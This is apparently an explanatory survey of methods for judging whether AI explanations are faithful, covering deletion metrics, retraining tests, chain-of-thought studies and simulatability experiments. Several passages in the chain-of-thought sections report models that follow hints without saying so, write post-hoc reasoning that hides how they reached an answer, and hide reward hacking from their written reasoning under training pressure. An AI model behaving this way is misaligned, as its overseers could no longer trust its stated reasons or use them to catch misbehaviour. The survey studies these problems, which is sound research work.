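Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that a review is negative, and an explanation highlights "waste of time". If the probability falls to 40% when those words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If it falls to 90% when only those words are kept, sufficiency is 0.05. Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Neither score depends on whether the model's prediction is correct. DeYoung and colleagues measure plausibility separately, by scoring agreement with human highlights. They don't claim that their scores are the best available.

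Both scores depend on how many words the explanation highlights. To avoid choosing a number, researchers remove words one at a time and average the effect. This gives the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a text of N words, removed in the order r,

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words in r)],

where f is the model's output and i runs from 1 to N. Removing the most important words first gives a version of comprehensiveness, and removing the least important first gives a version of sufficiency.

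### Comparing scores between models

Authors who claim to have built a more interpretable model sometimes report that explanations of it have a better AOPC than explanations of an older model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that this comparison can fail even if every explanation is perfect. They use two models that simply add up four inputs, each equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄,

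f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

The correct explanation of each model is its list of coefficients. Removing the inputs of f₁ one at a time, starting with the most important, lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For f₂, the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. f₂ scores higher only because more of its weight is on one input. The worst possible orderings score 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂, so the range of possible scores also differs between the models.

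Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by what is attainable for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Here is an invented example:

| Model | AOPC | Attainable range | Normalised AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.35 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.875 |

A's explanations look far more faithful on the raw scores, but B's score higher after normalisation because they came closer to the best ordering possible for B.

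The ranges of real models differ about as much as in this example. On short restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, Edin and colleagues found an average upper limit of around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. They also ranked twelve public models before and after normalisation. The rank correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.25 on news articles to 0.93 on film reviews for comprehensiveness, and from 0.43 to 1 for sufficiency. Rankings of explanation methods within a single model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99, so raw scores are still reasonable for comparing methods on the same model.

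They also list eleven published studies that compared raw scores across models. They didn't recompute the results, so it isn't known which conclusions would change. Doing so could take a lot of computation, because finding the exact limits means trying every order in which the words can be removed, and a 12-word text has 479 million. Their faster search gives a good approximation, though it needs much more computation for some datasets.

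*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) describes an older normalisation that divides the score by the drop in the model's output when the whole input is blank. This wouldn't help with f₁ and f₂, because both outputs would drop by 1 and the scores would stay at 0.75 and 0.90.

Normalisation also can't correct for how a model reacts to text with words deleted. Such texts were not in its training data, so its output may change because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing. Zhao and Aletras tried to reduce this problem by deleting only part of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to the word's supposed importance. They judged each score by how often it rated an explanation from a real method above a random one. Ordinary comprehensiveness did so 39% of the time, and the softer version 53%.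 Ties seem to count as failures, which may be why the first figure is below half. The comparison also assumes that explanations from real methods are more faithful than random ones, which is not always true.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with strange inputs by letting the model get used to them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

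1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the pixels that the map ranks highest, say the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. ROAR thus uses accuracy to judge an explanation, but it avoids the usual shortcut of relying on accuracy alone. Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random as a control, and removing the pixels a useful map ranks highest should lower accuracy more.

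On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, their network was right 76.7% of the time. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.5% with it, so most of the drop came from the images looking unfamiliar to the network. With retraining, three popular methods (gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did less damage than random removal on all three datasets, no matter what share of the pixels was removed. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy copies of a map, did far more damage.

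Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map describes. This matters when the images contain the same information twice. Suppose a network for reading X-rays relies on the letters printed at the edge, and a faithful map marks those letters. Once the letters are removed, a new network may learn to use the bones instead and be almost as accurate. ROAR would then give the faithful map a poor score.

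A good ROAR score can mislead too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the model, since it uses only the map, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because the pixels removed using a blurred map form whole patches, while a grainy map leaves scattered pixels from which a network can infer the rest. Retrained networks classified bird photos correctly 71% of the time when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% of the time when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed.

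The rectangle does not depend on the model, so a map may beat random pixels because of its shape. This could explain part of the lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. Random patches that match the map's own in size and smoothness would be a stricter control.

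## Written reasoning that improves answers and is read as an explanation

Heatmaps and attention plots take some skill to read. A language model can write a few sentences of reasoning before its answer, which are much easier to read. Writing this reasoning often makes the answer more accurate, and anyone can read it as an explanation.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this to get better answers to questions that take several steps. They put a few solved problems with the working written out before the new question, and the model imitated the format. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27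 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Wei and colleagues also listed a second benefit, "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which could help people find where the reasoning went wrong. They cautioned that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. Many later authors were less careful, including those whose methods or safety arguments depend on the written reasoning being faithful to that computation.

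Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found that 48 were logically and mathematically correct. This doesn't show that the model used that reasoning to find the answers, because a model could write valid reasoning for an answer it reached another way.

The shortcut is to reason that the text raised the score, so it reports the computation. The higher score does support a weaker conclusion, because

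gain in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled.

If accuracy rises from 40% to 55% when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, at least 15% of its answers changed, and those answers depended on the model writing something first. The gain doesn't show that they depended on the content of the text, or that the text includes everything that affected them. Many answers can depend on the writing even when the gain is small, since a model that changes 30% of its answers from wrong to right and 29% from right to wrong gains only one point.

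### Dots in place of reasoning

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. Longer text therefore means more computation, which might improve the answer whatever the words are. The obvious placebo control is to replace the reasoning with meaningless text.

Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried rows of dots up to the length of the longest chain of thought for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight tasks and fell slightly on some. Pfau and Merrill (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found that dots helped on two hard algorithmic problems, but only after they trained their models to use them.

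Some recent models benefit from filler text without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested several open models on short two-step puzzles. On a puzzle about letter positions, filler text raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 61% to 70%. On a puzzle that involves adding two facts, a string of 50 counting tokens raised a Kimi model's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. A large Qwen model gained four points on the first puzzle and nothing on the second. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the benefit comes from extra calculation on the question.

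The old null results no longer rule out extra computation as the source of a gain in accuracy. Researchers who want to attribute the gain to the content of the reasoning need to report the same model's accuracy when filler of the same length replaces the reasoning.

The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that a model that has written "3" can start its next calculation from that 3. Dots, unlike words, carry no results, so they allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of them. If a problem needs a longer sequence than the network's layers allow, the intermediate results have to pass through the text.

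Written reasoning could in principle improve a model's answers through information that people misread, such as a code in the choice of words. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by having a language model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the model they tested probably wasn't using such a code.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues also directly measured how much answers depend on the written reasoning. They cut each chain off after every sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence of five, the other four did not change that answer. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. One problem required calculating 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model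 calculated 6% and chose the wrong option.

The table gives results for five of the eight tasks. The last two columns show dependence scores, roughly the chance that a cut or a mistake changes the answer, averaged over the places where the cut or mistake can occur.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence (cuts) | Dependence (mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
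| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy by four points on TruthfulQA and one point on LogiQA, yet the answers depended on it more than twice as much on LogiQA. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, but the answers still depended on it. Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between the accuracy gain and this dependence. When dependence is measured by cutting the reasoning short, their figures for all eight tasks give a correlation of about 0.7, but it falls to −0.1 without AQuA. A gain of a few points is therefore almost useless for predicting dependence, though a very large gain may be informative.

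More capable models can also depend less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning.

The forum post objects to calling this unfaithfulness. Suppose someone takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the main language of Paris is... You then get your voice back and say "French". The test with inserted mistakes would count you as unfaithful because your answer doesn't follow from your stated reasons, even though those reasons weren't yours and the answer is correct.

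The post also points out that text can be accurate without affecting the answer. A model might settle an easy question before writing anything and then accurately record how it did so, in which case cutting the record would not change the answer. Low dependence on the text is therefore a reason to doubt that the text explains the answer, but it isn't proof. Barez and colleagues add that a changed answer may only be a reaction to strange text, as in tests that delete words from a model's input.

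### Hints that change the answer

Since nobody has a full record of a model's computation, some researchers introduce a cause of their own and check whether the text mentions it. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Then

acknowledgement rate = switched cases that mention the hint / all switched cases.

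In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for them.

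Chen and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put an explicit hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also describe a case where researchers traced a model's internal activity on a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested the answer 4. The model's text gave a cosine as 0.8 and derived 4 from it, but internally the model had worked backwards from 4 to find a value that would produce it.

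In a larger study, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (January 2026), Mehta tested 11 models on exam questions that each contained a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a tag marking that answer as verified. When given an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for a Qwen model with very few trials. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

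The 20.7% isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' figures, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. A model that correctly says what GDP stands for has little reason to discuss a tag with a different answer. In Mehta's tables, which allow a better estimate, 3,008 of 3,819 responses didn't mention the hint under either the ordinary instruction or a version telling the model its reasoning was being monitored, but only 382 of those gave the hinted answer. Models therefore followed a hint without mentioning it in about 10% of trials, or somewhat fewer, since they might have chosen some of those wrong answers anyway.

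The 99.4% is doubtful too, because asking about a hint suggests to the model that there was one. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, 68.2% of 220 responses counted as reporting one. Some of these may have been miscounted, because a program searched the responses for words such as "hint" and "notice", so "I notice no hints" might have counted as a report. Either way, the study can't show that models chose to leave anything out. It does suggest that asking models to report hints makes their answers worse. In another experiment, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models followed the hints more often.

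How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on how it is presented. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) compared hints presented as leaked answers with hints presented as a user's opinion. On one reasoning dataset, accuracy reached 87% with leaked answers and 77% with opinions. But the models mentioned the leaked answers only 1–3% of the time, compared with 17–47% for the opinions.

It also matters which text people read, because reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open model. The hint was mentioned in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking text in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed about two thirds of the influences. The study detected mentions by keyword, so some texts may mention the hint without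 saying that it had any effect.

### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues list four conditions a chain of thought should meet to count as a faithful explanation. In their example, a model finds the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm.

- **Causal relevance:** each step makes a difference to the answer. If the model still answers 30 after someone replaces a step with its negation, that step was irrelevant.
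- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the written reasoning. If the prompt contains the false sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model answers 32 without mentioning it, the written steps weren't the real reason.
- **Completeness:** the text discloses every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

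Soundness fits awkwardly in this list. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't a strict requirement because a model can reason incorrectly. If a model's calculation is faulty, a faithful account of it has to include the fault, so soundness seems better suited to judging whether the reasoning is good than whether the account of it is true.

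An accuracy gain from written reasoning is evidence only that some of the answers depend causally on that reasoning. It doesn't show which steps were relevant, and a model can reach a correct answer even when its steps are unsound. For example, it may write that the third side is 16 cm, use 13 cm in the next line without comment, and still get the right perimeter.

Completeness is the hardest condition to check, because text can be coherent even when it leaves out a cause. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, researchers found a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, working alongside other addition features. When they prompted the model to explain how it got the answer, its output described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The explanation came after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of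 thought, but a chain of thought could leave out the lookup table in the same way.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any short account in words must leave things out, and leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the account false.

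They first repeated the usual hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the chains unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also tested those chains by training the models to forget one reasoning step at a time. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it.

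Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question x and reasoning c. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, and cₕ the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability with the original question and reasoning. If adding only the hint raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If swapping in only the new reasoning raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. Zaman and Srivastava used reasoning chains that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets.

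This is good evidence that such chains influence the model's answer. Even text that omits the professor can move the model towards the professor's answer. But the complaint was that the chains are incomplete, and the result shows only that the answer depends on them. A reader can see how the argument leads to B but not that the model argued for B because of the professor, so they would probably expect the same answer without the hint.

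Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and measured how often at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this rate reached nearly 90% for one model at k = 16, and they take this as a sign that limited space caused the omissions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if each chain independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A user who read a single chain would then see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. When hints were hidden in formatting, sampling more chains hardly raised this rate for the small models.

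They claim only that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful, and their experiments support that. The disagreement with Barez and colleagues is partly about whether a chain must be complete to be faithful. That question matters less if readers say what they need the text for. A reader looking for an arithmetic slip may only need the answer to depend on the written steps. But a chain that leaves out a user's opinion is useless for finding out whether that opinion swayed the model, even if the rest of the chain is right.

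Barez and colleagues accept that written steps can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, and that people can use them to catch misbehaviour. According to the forum post, this should fail mainly where training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes evidence of this from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Mentions of reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from view, mentions stayed roughly constant.

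## Simulatability: can a person predict what the model will do?

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still help someone predict how the model will answer the next question. Simulatability tests measure this usefulness by how well people predict the model's outputs.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The nurses who predicted the hospital scorecard's outputs were doing forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing counterfactual simulation by asking people what change would alter the output, but later researchers usually choose the change themselves and ask people to predict the new output. For instance, participants are told that a model rejected a loan application, then asked whether it would still do so if the applicant earned more.

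People might have made the same correct predictions without the explanation, so the quantity that matters is

effect of the explanation = accuracy with it − accuracy without it,

where accuracy is the share of the model's outputs that people predict correctly, whether or not those outputs are right.

### How model accuracy distorts the score

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A person who knows nothing about the model simply gives what they think is the true answer. They are right with probability h, and the model is right with probability m. With only two possible answers, they agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

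hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

For h = 0.8 and m = 0.7, agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. For a more accurate model with m = 0.9, it is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Agreement rises by 12 percentage points although nobody has explained either model, so the rise alone does not show that people understand the more accurate model better.

Subtracting the score without an explanation removes those 12 points. But an explanation can also teach people the task, for instance by pointing out a sarcastic phrase they had missed. If explanations raise h from 0.8 to 0.9 in this way and reveal nothing else about the model, agreement rises by

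(0.9 − 0.8) × (2m − 1).

That is 4 points for the model with m = 0.7 and 8 points for the one with m = 0.9, so the same explanations seem twice as helpful for the more accurate model.

Researchers can prevent this by choosing test items so that the model is right on half of them. Then m is 0.5 on the test, so 2m − 1 is 0, and getting better at the task no longer helps people predict the model's answers. To score above 50%, they have to predict some of the model's mistakes.

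Even with balanced items, researchers need a comparison without explanations, because people may struggle with the same reviews that the model gets wrong. If people correctly judge 90% of the reviews the model gets right but only 60% of those it gets wrong, they agree with it on 65% of the items (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) without knowing anything about it.

### Trees, regressions and small networks

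Another solution is to use a task where people can't guess the true answer, so that h is 0.5 and agreement is 50% whatever the model's accuracy. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) used made-up data with inputs such as "a: −80, b: 200". The data were so simple that every kind of model in the study reached 100% accuracy, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results.

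The study recruited 1,000 people online and analysed responses from the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made an effort. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) and a small neural network. The tree was a flow chart, and the other two were arithmetic worksheets with blanks to fill in. After working out the model's output, people saw a slightly changed input and predicted the new output. On the worksheets, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Random guessing would get either question right 50% of the time.

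| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did better than chance everywhere except on the changed inputs for neural networks. This supports the common belief that decision trees are easier to follow, at least for models of this size and in these formats. But people made more mistakes on trees that took more steps, so a decision tree may still be hard to follow. Some people needed over half an hour to work through a network with only three nodes in its hidden layer.

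### Five kinds of explanation

Slack and colleagues compared models, so their experiment can't show whether adding an explanation to a given model helps. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

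In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with explanations of its predictions for the originals.

Hase and Bansal balanced the forward test between items the model got right and items it got wrong. In the counterfactual test, each edit had a 50% chance of leaving the model's prediction unchanged. They also made students answer every item, because otherwise an explanation that covers only a few easy cases could look very good.

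The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The middle two columns group the answers by dataset, and the last two group the same answers by test.

| Method | What students saw | Reviews | Census | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few words or facts | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly always gives this prediction | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
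| Prototype | The most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | Edits that flip the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on the census records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, about one would be expected to reach significance by chance, so even these two are uncertain. The 95% intervals extend about nine points either way, so the other methods may also have helped. The same students took both rounds, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the material a second time. The study could have measured this effect by having a separate group repeat the test without explanations.

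One failure shows that people need an explanation to tell them what would change the model's prediction. The model had called "a bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive. This gave students a sufficient condition for the prediction, but the edited review said "teary" instead, along with other changes, so the rule no longer applied. Students who had seen an explanation of any kind gave only 7 correct answers out of 13 on this item.

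Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings didn't detectably predict whether students predicted the model's output correctly, and the composite explanations had some of the highest ratings but no clear effect on how often students were right. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the output. The prototype method is itself a model, and it was slightly less accurate than the networks that LIME explained (81.9% against 83.5% on the census records), so its counterfactual result, if it holds up, came without any gain in model accuracy.

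### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also help people predict an output by nearly stating it. Hase and Bansal avoided this in the forward test by testing people on different cases from the ones they explained. This doesn't work for an explanation that covers only one case, so *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score for written explanations that adjusts for this problem. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and the choices are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is that they "are likely to be exhausted", so a reader can pick out the model's choice without the question.

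To compute the score, a simulator predicts the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. The explanation leaks if it is enough by itself for a correct prediction. The leakage-adjusted score is

LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on the other items),

where the gain is the accuracy with both minus the accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 80% of explanations leak, and they raise accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the rest lower it from 70% to 55%. The overall gain is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 15 = 25 points, but LAS is only (35 − 15)/2 = 10.

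Hase and colleagues don't count leakage as a fault, since explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on the other. Their adjusted score, LAS, stops leakage from hiding the effect of explanations that don't leak. On a set of common-sense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for explanations by people. But LAS was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the people's. The score has a weakness when nearly all explanations leak. If 97% do, the other 3% determine half of the result.

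Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations depended more on leakage than on anything else the researchers measured. Accuracy was not a good indicator of LAS either. On the dataset of sentence pairs, training models to explain themselves changed their accuracy by less than half a point, while their LAS ranged from −15.8 to 6.7.

### Explanations that language models write about themselves

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers. It reported that these explanations often misled people about how a model would answer related questions, and that more plausible explanations didn't lead to better predictions. But it measured people's accuracy only when they had explanations, so it couldn't show whether they would have done better or worse without them.

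Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included that comparison. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a heart patient, and asked for a diagnosis and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the diagnosis for a real patient who differed in one or two features. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because there is less room to improve on a high baseline, they also report

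normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen models produced better explanations, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Self-explanations were consistently better, which is some evidence of self-knowledge, but about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model. The two models may have answered for the same reasons, or any sensible explanation may help a predictor with the task.

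Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about short passages in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. A language model predicted how Llama would answer a second question about the same passage. Seeing Llama's step-by-step reasoning about the first question raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points, but it also raised its accuracy on other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the task that applied to other models too. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which helps with answering a question about when that office was founded. A short justification written after the answer added only 3.2 points.

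Explanations also help more on some tasks than others. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but that there was much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. They first looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the input names to a and b. A stronger language model read such conversations and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the three tools than with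 the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something, so the result may be specific to everyday behaviour.

### Can a language model stand in for the person?

Most of these recent experiments use language models as the predictors, which are cheaper than people and can answer thousands of items. But language models are often good at the task themselves, so they can predict an accurate model's answers without using the explanation.

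Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found evidence of this using small language models as simulators. They selected items so that the classifier was right on half of them, which meant that always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70%. These simulators must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, although they had seen none of its predictions.

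Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. When the classifier had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another used "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods had an average score of 71.2%.

Renaming the classes "Class_0" and "Class_1" keeps the simulator from just solving the task, but explanations can then score well by revealing which class is which. Poché and colleagues included a dummy explanation that only names the real class, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It beat every real method, though it contains nothing about how the classifier decides. They recommend including a dummy like this in every such test and using more items that the classifier gets wrong. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before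 answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations, though larger models are also better at solving the task directly.

Direct comparisons give only limited support for using a language model in place of people as the simulator. Hase and colleagues did their language model's simulation task themselves on 600 items. Their judgments of whether an explanation gave away the answer correlated fairly well with the model's (0.53), but their item-by-item scores for how much the explanation helped correlated at only 0.29.

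Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people and two language models to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Across all the models explained, explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker language-model judge by about 30 points and that of the stronger one by about 15. However, judges could decline to guess, and this counted as an error. In one condition, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, mainly because it answered 91% of the questions instead of 57%. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

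The people had to guess every time, and explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. This gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 may well be chance. But their confidence in their predictions clearly rose, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the items that both answered, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. A large gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that people would gain too.

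## Studies with people: understanding, trust and joint accuracy

Explanations can make people more confident in their predictions about a model without making those predictions noticeably better. People in a study may also do better with a model, or like it more, for reasons that have little to do with understanding it, so neither result by itself shows that they understood it. Only about a tenth of explainability papers at leading machine learning conferences include a user study, so readers may give any positive result too much credit.

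### Choices in a user study

Researchers must first choose who takes part. Suh and colleagues found that many papers recruited college students to test tools meant for people such as pilots or doctors, while others relied on two or three experts. Many of the papers didn't disclose how participants were related to the authors, although a colleague may be inclined to judge a method favorably.

Researchers also choose a task and a comparison group. Participants may predict what the model will do, or make their own decision with its help. If people who see a recommendation and an explanation decide better than people who get no help, the recommendation alone could be responsible, so the study needs another group that sees only the recommendation. Suh and colleagues also found papers that compared an explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

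Finally, researchers choose an outcome, which limits what they can conclude.

| Outcome | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Preference: which version people like or find clear | People may be willing to use it |
| Trust: how much people say they rely on the model, or do rely on it | People will tend to follow it, whether or not they should |
| Decision accuracy: how often their final decisions are right | People do this task better with this help |
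| Error detection: how often they overrule the model when it is wrong | People can supervise the model on cases like these |

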